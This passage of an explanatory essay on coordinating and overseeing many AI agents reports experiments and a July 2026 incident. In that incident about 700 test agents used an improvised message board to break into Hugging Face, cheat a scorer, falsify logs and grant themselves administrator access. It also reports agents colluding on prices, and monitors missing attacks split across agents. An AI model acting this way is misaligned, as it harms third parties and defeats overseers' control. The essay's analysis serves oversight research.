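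He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, also found a gap between occasional and constant exchange. They trained a network of 215 million weights for 50,000 steps with eight workers. Exchanging at every step gave a loss of 2.723, and DiLoCo, with 100 exchanges, gave 2.802. Their method gave 2.784 with 73 exchanges, which means its perplexity was about 6 per cent higher than with constant exchange. The method measures how far the workers' copies of the network have moved and how much of that movement cancels out when they are averaged, then lengthens the interval between exchanges if both look normal. Late in training each step changes the weights less, so the copies can go longer without an exchange. The gap nearly closed when they gave further training to an existing network of 8 billion weights, though it scored 22.6 per cent on a programming test, compared with 25.6 per cent with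 constant exchange.

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best settings change with the number of workers and the interval between exchanges, and that finding them takes a lot of computation. On a network with 823 million weights, the paper's rules for adapting settings from a small network gave a loss 8.1 per cent lower than the usual rules did. That difference is larger than any in the table, so some comparisons may partly reflect how well each method was tuned.

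Researchers also disagree about how exact the exchange should be. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the quality lost in averaging as a trade-off for DiLoCo's reduced communication and looks for better ways to combine the copies. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the workers instead never match exactly but mix their weights often enough to keep disagreement low, much like the stations that averaged their estimates with their neighbours. The paper reports results ranging from comparable to very close to DiLoCo's, and better resistance to failed messages.

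A few workers on slow links can train a network of several billion weights with little or no loss in performance. The trend with size suggests that much larger networks would lose even less, but the largest network in these tests had 12 billion weights.

### The same weights with different contexts

An agent's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can learn about its current job only from its context, meaning the instructions, files, messages and results it has received so far. If one agent reads a file at 10:00 and another edits it at 10:05, the first still has the old version in its context until it reads the file again, even if both agents have identical weights.

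Copies of a model share the same weights, so one copy is likely to understand a message much as another meant it, and the message can be short. But the weights can't contain news that arrived after training.

Contexts are also harder to merge than weights, because two conversations can't be averaged and one agent has to read what the other has written. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) estimates that passing on context takes agents about as much effort as acting on it. If so, bringing four other agents fully up to date may take an agent as much effort as several more pieces of its own work.

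### Small teams with assigned or self-chosen work

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether limits from distributed computing apply to teams of language models. Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The team had to complete twenty programming subtasks that together made a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data or a picture. In the most parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain, each depending on the one before, and in the most serial version, sixteen depended on one another.

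Even perfect coordination can't speed up a chain. If a fraction p of the work can be done in parallel, s agents can finish at most

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The researchers set p at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions, so five agents could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

In one experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. In the other, the agents chose their own and could discuss the choice.

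| Median result | Assigned work | Self-chosen work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was slower than one agent working alone. Its members edited the same file at once, overwrote files others had finished, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent talked but completed nothing. Their one advantage was that they spent less time waiting for slow members, because an agent that finished early could take over unclaimed work.

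The comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-organised teams. The researchers knew exactly how the subtasks depended on one another, so the assigned teams started with a correct plan and spent no time making it. An agent that had to work out the plan itself might do worse. The experiment supports agreeing on a plan beforehand when the structure of the work is known.

On the most serial work, assigned teams also used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Yubin Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which Mieczkowski and colleagues cite. In their results, teams tended to help when work divided into independent parts, but could do worse than one agent when the steps were closely linked.

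### Dozens of agents on one project

Anthropic tried larger groups on two kinds of work. In one test, 45 agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and submitted them to a separate agent that decided whether each one was valid and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code the independent agents had been directed to. Within that code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

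The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so they complemented each other. But this job needs little shared knowledge, because no agent's work depends on another agent finding a flaw. The forum mainly has to prevent duplicates.

The second job was to build a text-based fantasy game to play in a web browser. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked on it for 12 hours, with a forum and a shared store of code. Agents submitted proposed changes, which could then be merged into the main version. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups submitted 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of changes they merged also fell sharply as their groups grew.

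Groups of agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Anthropic measured this separation by how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Only Sonnet 5 groups merged a high proportion of their changes while also having a relatively large amount of other agents' code in each agent's files. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one chief executive, made little difference.

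Staying in one's own files is a reasonable way to avoid collisions, like keeping A's crews west of the stream. It works less well when the parts have to fit together, as the halves of a firebreak do. Neither measure shows whether the agents had a shared idea of the game. All the games were bad, with speeds people couldn't follow and screens that were hard to understand. Anthropic partly blames the models' poor taste in games, so coordination wasn't the only problem.

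### Facts that only one agent has

Suppose four crew chiefs must choose between a northern and a southern evacuation road. All four know the same two facts in favour of the northern road. Each also knows one fact in favour of the southern road that the others don't. If every fact counts equally, the southern road is better, by four facts to two. But each chief knows two facts for the northern road and only one for the southern, so without discussion they would all vote for the wrong road. Four short messages sharing the southern facts would be enough to correct the error.

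In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts needed to choose the right option are split among the members of a group. Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, who discussed two options in cases such as hiring or buying property and then voted. The right option won a majority in about 85 per cent of 400 trials with Claude Mythos 5, but in 17 to 36 per cent with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

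Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The weaker groups scored lower because the facts all their members had pointed to the wrong option, and discussion didn't bring out enough of the facts that only some members had. In experiments with people, discussion also tends to focus on what everyone already knows. Members either never mention what only they know or don't press it once the group seems to agree.

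*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) used 65 tasks of this kind. Before discussion, agents chose correctly in 8 to 22 per cent of cases. Discussion helped only partly. Versions of GPT-5 reasoned better than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini when they had all the facts, but were not substantially better in groups. The study calls this a structural limitation. Mythos 5's result suggests that a stronger model can overcome most of it, although the two studies used different tasks.

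Agents can also trust each other too much. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could identify the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. As that rate rose between runs, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Making agents more sceptical in general would help here but worsen the hidden-profile problem, where a group has to believe the one member who knows something new.

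Adding agents doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *Flag Game* (2026), each agent receives private evidence about a hidden flag, exchanges reports with others and guesses the country. As groups grew, accuracy rose over some ranges of size and fell over others. Groups that mixed different agents did better than uniform ones, and groups did better when their instructions encouraged agents to take the others into account. According to the paper, the game is deliberately simple, so these results shouldn't be applied directly to working systems.

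### Copies that make the same choice

Agents in a uniform group can make the same choices and run into the same failures. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents running on one model started at the same time. Each could create a branch, or separate line of work, under any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those on similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have talked to each other.

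The agents needed a way to break the tie, as did the two stations that both sent a crew to one bridge. Adding each agent's number to its branch name would have been enough. Numbering agents is not enough when they must share a limited resource. In another test, agents that shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,000.

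Majority voting also helps less when agents are similar, because they tend to make the same errors. If five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time. If all five make the same errors, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look more certain than it is.

Agents that think alike can coordinate with very little communication. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents coordinated their prices, which left customers worse off. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

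Agents in real use will differ more than these did, because they will have different contexts and often different models. But Anthropic expects them to behave more alike than people would when many of them face the same situation.

### What a shared memory has to record

An agent's context is limited, so teams keep plans, results and notes in shared files or forums. Agents can read these at any time, even if they start later. Anthropic suggests using a central forum to agree on good practice, but doesn't specify how agents should treat what they find there. Three kinds of entry need rules that a plain folder of notes doesn't provide.

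Some entries are out of date. "All tests pass" may have been true at 10:00 and false after someone changed the code at 10:20. If the note identifies the version of the code the agent tested, a reader can check whether that version is still current. Like B's wind readings, a note about something outside the code, such as a price or a server's status, needs the time of the observation.

Other entries contradict each other. The software programmers use to store code detects when two people change the same lines, but it doesn't check whether changes in different places make sense together. One agent may switch a temperature reading to Fahrenheit while another writes a warning that assumes Celsius. The software merges both changes, and the warning goes off at the wrong temperature. In written notes, even a direct contradiction can go unnoticed. It's safer to keep both notes until an agent has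 checked which is right, as with the conflicting reports of the burning bridge.

Entries without a source are the hardest to judge. If one agent guesses that a program fails because of a slow database and two others repeat this in their notes, a fourth may mistake one guess for three separate findings, as the stations did when they counted one satellite image several times. Naming the source in each note would prevent this. In the test with the scouts, the agent could learn to ignore the liar only because it knew which scout had sent each report. Naming sources helps less when the agents are copies of one model, since two of them can make the same mistake independently.

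The search for security flaws came closest to having such rules, because a finding counted only after review by other agents and a separate decision. But reviewers can test a security flaw more easily than a note about what a customer wants or why the team dropped an earlier plan.

### Poor communication and poor judgement

In the hidden-profile test, a single agent given everything the group knew was nearly always right. The models could therefore reason about the facts well enough, and the groups went wrong in exchanging them. Their link had none of the four defects that affect the stations, and the agents could have sent each other everything in a few lines, so they must have misjudged what to say or whom to believe.

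Anthropic's figures don't show which of these was more common. A simple way to tell them apart would be to repeat the test but have each agent list all its facts before anyone gave an opinion. If accuracy then rose to nearly 100 per cent, the agents had been failing to share what they knew. If it didn't, they had been giving too little weight to facts that only one of them reported.

The coding teams had more of a communication problem. An agent that overwrites another agent's file may be acting sensibly on an old copy, and a more intelligent agent with the same copy could make the same mistake. Stronger models can reduce such collisions by checking for changes more often or by staying out of shared files, but checking takes time and tokens. Amdahl's law also limits the speedup from adding agents, however capable they are.

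Failures of judgement are mostly less common in newer models, which merge more of their changes and detect lies better. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models when facts were divided among agents. When agents that were unaware of each other worked on the same program under contradictory orders, they took the interference for hostility and sabotaged one another, but 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 trials ended in a truce.

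Anthropic nevertheless argues that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring good coordination. Its own results are mixed, since the improvement with divided facts is large but appears in only one model. Its examples of conformity don't compare stronger models with weaker ones, but there is little reason to expect conformity to go away by itself, because copies of a better model still share their weights and will tend to make the same choice when they see the same thing.

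## What an overseer of many agents can know and do

An overseer is a person or system that watches the parts and may correct or stop them. Suppose a regional officer supervises stations A and B from a town 50 kilometres away. She learns about both slopes from reports, which arrive late and leave things out, and her orders take time to reach the stations. She is therefore another part of the system, with the same limits as the others.

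An overseer of AI agents is also much slower than the agents. If one person watches 100 agents and spends a minute on each, every agent works unobserved for 99 minutes at a time. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds completes almost 600 steps in that time.

### Counting crews on the move

Suppose station A has six crews, station B has four, and two of A's crews drive over the ridge to B. The officer phones A before they leave and hears "six". She phones B after they arrive and again hears "six", so she counts twelve crews when there are ten. If she had phoned A after they left and B before they arrived, she would have counted eight. Every answer was correct when she heard it. Even if both stations had counted at exactly noon, she would have missed any crew on the road.

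*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a method for recording the state of a whole system without a shared clock or a pause in the work. Each part records its own state and the messages in transit to it on each link. A special message called a marker separates the messages a part sent before recording its state from those it sent afterwards.

Any part can start by recording its state. As soon as a part has recorded its state, it sends a marker along each outgoing link before sending anything else. If a part receives a marker before it has recorded its state, it records its state immediately and records that link as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it records the link as holding the messages that arrived on it after that recording and before the marker.

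Suppose B's staff start while the two crews are on the road. They write down four crews and send a marker to A. When it arrives, A's staff write down their four remaining crews, record the road from B as empty and send a marker to B. The two crews reach B before A's marker does. B's staff therefore record two crews on the road from A, and the officer gets 4, 4 and 2, which add up to ten.

The marker must not overtake the crews. Chandy and Lamport assume that links lose nothing and deliver everything in order. If A's staff sent the marker by radio, it would arrive before the trucks, B's staff would record an empty road and the total would be eight. A's staff could instead put the marker in a car that follows the trucks. Or they could radio B's staff that they have sent two crews so far. B's staff would know that none had arrived when they counted, so they could work out that two were on the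 way.

### Lasting and passing conditions

A snapshot can show a situation that never occurred. Suppose A's staff record at noon that their crew is in camp, and send B's staff a marker that arrives at 12:10. At 12:01 A's crew moves onto the saddle of the ridge, where B's crew is already working. B's crew returns to camp at 12:05, and B's staff record it there when the marker arrives. The snapshot shows an empty saddle, although at least one crew was there the whole time and both were there for four minutes.

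Chandy and Lamport prove that the recorded state was at least possible. The same events, in a different order, could have taken the system from its state at the start of the snapshot to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end. In the example, B's crew could have left before A's crew arrived, because no message connected the two moves.

This makes snapshots reliable for conditions that stay true once they become true, which Chandy and Lamport call stable properties. The deadlock between the crews that needed each other's pump and hose is an example. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, it still exists when the snapshot ends. If the snapshot shows no deadlock, there was none when it began, but one may have developed since, so the overseer has to keep taking snapshots.

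Neither answer is reliable for a temporary condition, such as two crews being on the saddle at once. The snapshot in the example missed the period when the saddle was crowded and showed it as empty, though it was never empty.

A password leaked outside the company is a lasting condition, while two agents editing the same file is a passing one. Overseers can sometimes turn a passing condition into a lasting one by having the agents keep logs. "Agent 7 had access to the payroll at some time today" remains true after agent 7 gives up its access, so a later snapshot of the logs will show it, though perhaps after the damage is done. To show that two things happened at the same moment, an overseer also needs log entries timed by accurate clocks.

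The method needs a complete list of the parts and links. If agents have a link that the overseer doesn't know about, no marker travels along it, and the snapshot omits whatever that link carries. The parts must also record their own states truthfully.

### Dangers that no single record shows

A danger can go unnoticed even when the records are complete and truthful, if nobody reads them together. Knowledge of the danger is then distributed, as it was when each station knew of only one blocked road and no station knew the village was cut off.

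*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude to run the campaign, splitting it into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to stop it. A monitor that checks each agent's record separately can assess every record correctly and still miss the campaign.

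Comparing every combination of records soon becomes impossible. The records of 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs and 287 million groups of three. Sorting the records by a shared feature, such as the account or computer the agents used, takes less work, but the overseer has to guess which feature matters.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing research organisation METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack.

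The agents used the board to share findings and divide up work. They adopted words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other, but they still sometimes came into conflict. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others.

Their shared picture was also wrong on a central point. Many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents agreed on this, although none had been able to observe the scoring, and OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents spent days trying to get around the imagined check, and METR found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer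 worked.

The people responsible for the agents knew less about these exchanges than the agents did, and what they knew was spread among several teams. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that one internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to a test in which agents used such a board. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on the service that hosted the board, and took it offline. The leaders of the incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

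A short message to those leaders in May might have helped. But the staff who found the board in June advised that the test didn't need to stop, so better communication alone might not have been enough.

Each company also had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The companies did not realize until then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

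OpenAI had switched off much of its usual monitoring for these tests, including the system that reviews agents' actions in its products, so the incident doesn't show how well the usual monitoring would have worked. Its security monitoring was still running and raised several alerts. OpenAI later ran the review system on some of the records and reports that it would have flagged many dangerous actions.

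Putting the records together afterwards was expensive. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing one transcript from each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform would cost about $9 million. Routine monitoring can cost much less because it doesn't reconstruct a whole incident.

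Even then, the researchers had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says these agents were often unreliable and expects that some of their errors remain. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with METR, and could remove information that wasn't public. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

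### Orders to stop and permission that lapses

An order to stop works only if it arrives. If each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost and the overseer sends the order three times, about one agent in 1,000 will miss it. If the link is down, every agent misses it and keeps working until someone repairs the link.

The overseer can instead give the agents permission that expires unless she renews it. In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton described such an arrangement, called a lease, for computers that keep copies of shared files. A computer may rely on its copy only until the lease runs out, so the central server never has to wait longer than that for a computer it can't reach. An overseer could similarly let each agent work for an hour at a time, and stop an agent by not renewing its permission.

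Suppose an agent asks for a renewal just before the hour ends, and tries twice more if it gets no answer. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all three fail on average once in 1,000 periods, and the agent stops unnecessarily. If the link breaks, the agent can work for at most another hour, which happens when the break comes just after a renewal. Once that hour is over, the overseer knows that the agent has stopped, even without hearing from it. This works only if the agent's clock does not run slow and the agent counts the hour from when it sent its request, since the overseer can only have granted the renewal later.

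The table shows what happens with shorter and longer permissions. It assumes that each needless stop costs two hours of work.

| Length of permission | Longest run after the link breaks | Needless stops for each agent | Work lost to needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes | One every 4 days | 2% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | One every 6 weeks | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 1 day | One every 3 years | 0.01% |

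Short permissions make sense for agents that could do a lot of harm in an hour. But with 1,200 agents and one-hour permissions, one agent stops needlessly about every 50 minutes, which delays any others waiting for its work. A real break in the link is much worse. If it lasts three hours, every agent loses between two and three hours, no matter how many times it asks for a renewal.

Stopping can also be dangerous for a crew halfway up a burning slope or an agent halfway through moving a database, so each agent needs a safe way to finish or undo its task when its permission runs out.

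The agents must also be unable to renew their own permission. During the events of July, some agents gained the ability to issue themselves new administrator access. It is safer to set an expiry on something the agents need and can't produce, such as access to the computers that run the model. Those computers must then be outside the agents' control.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Companies usually test models one agent at a time. Anderson argues that this isn't enough, because a group of agents may lack safety properties that every member has, and may have dangerous abilities that no member has alone.

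The July incident gives this some support. Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it. But most agents seem to have found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to join. Anderson acknowledges this, and calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative because many details were still unknown.

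Anderson cites a formal result from *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026). The paper studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In its model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The paper illustrates the problem with two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. The table shows how one system scores.

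| This system's choice | The other acts | The other waits | The other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, a system does best by waiting for human approval, so each is corrigible on its own. When both are on and both wait, neither gains by changing its choice. But the same is true if both act without waiting, since a system that expects the other to act scores 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Each can then skip human approval because it expects the other to skip it.

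The countries in this example are rivals, but the main theorems are about agents that all receive the same payoff. An agent is unsure how much its action is worth, and knows that the person approving it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose its estimate follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². It then waits for approval if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. An agent waits when it is uncertain enough about its own judgement, and is less willing to wait for a person who makes more mistakes. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

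If the values of the agents' actions add up, agents that would each wait alone also wait in a group of any size. Corrigibility can fail when the actions affect each other. Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. An agent whose action has an average value μ of 0.4 would wait if alone. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action is worth 0.55 on average, which is above the limit for waiting, so it acts without asking.

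Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that would each wait for approval when alone can have other stable outcomes when they act together. They don't show how often real agents would end up in a worse one. Most of their analysis covers two agents that have fixed beliefs and can't communicate, while the agents in July exchanged messages constantly. The result is a good reason not to infer from tests of individual agents that a group of them is safe, but it doesn't show that groups usually behave worse.

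### Comparing agents with brains, swarms and organisations

When the agent leading a group gives a clear account of what the group is doing, an overseer learns only what that agent knows or believes. The overseer may mistake the account for evidence that the group has one plan. The split-brain patient who explained why he had chosen a shovel also gave a clear account, although the part of his brain that spoke had not seen the snow that prompted the choice.

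METR had a similar problem with the agents that summarised transcripts for it. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. A second agent, asked to check this description, suggested that it might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

An overseer of AI agents can question every agent separately, whereas researchers who tested split-brain patients could get spoken answers from only one hemisphere in most patients. But if the agents are copies of one model, they may fill gaps in their knowledge with the same invented story, so matching answers are weak evidence. A better test is to ask each agent about details that only it could have seen and compare the answers with independent records.

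A swarm can choose well without anyone being able to explain the choice. No bee knows why one nest site beat the others. Beekeepers can accept that because bees have chosen nests for millions of years, but a new group of agents has no such track record. An overseer who wants to know why the group made a decision has to keep its messages and votes and reconstruct the decision from them. Agents write down much of their reasoning, which helps, but some of the July transcripts show that these records can be false.

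Majority voting helps less when the agents are similar, so agreement among a quorum of bees is also better evidence than agreement among copies of the same agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that agents often share training data and fail in similar ways, and that when one agent makes something up, the agents that read it can accept it as a premise.

Large organisations delegate decisions but check the results. Managers have a reason to be honest between audits because falsifying the figures could end their careers. Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. Companies could give agents lasting identities and records, but an agent may not care about its record the way a manager does.

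If one copy of a model falsifies its log, the others may well do so in the same situation, so the overseer has reason to check or stop them all. Auditing a small sample of copies can therefore expose a widespread fault, provided that the sample includes the situation that triggers it. Audits of plant managers may reveal less, because finding one dishonest manager gives headquarters little information about the other 50.

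The same similarity is a weakness when the auditor is another copy, because the auditor may excuse or overlook the fault. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. Even different models can share training data and make the same mistakes, so overseers also need evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as a bank's own list of payments or a log the agents can't edit.
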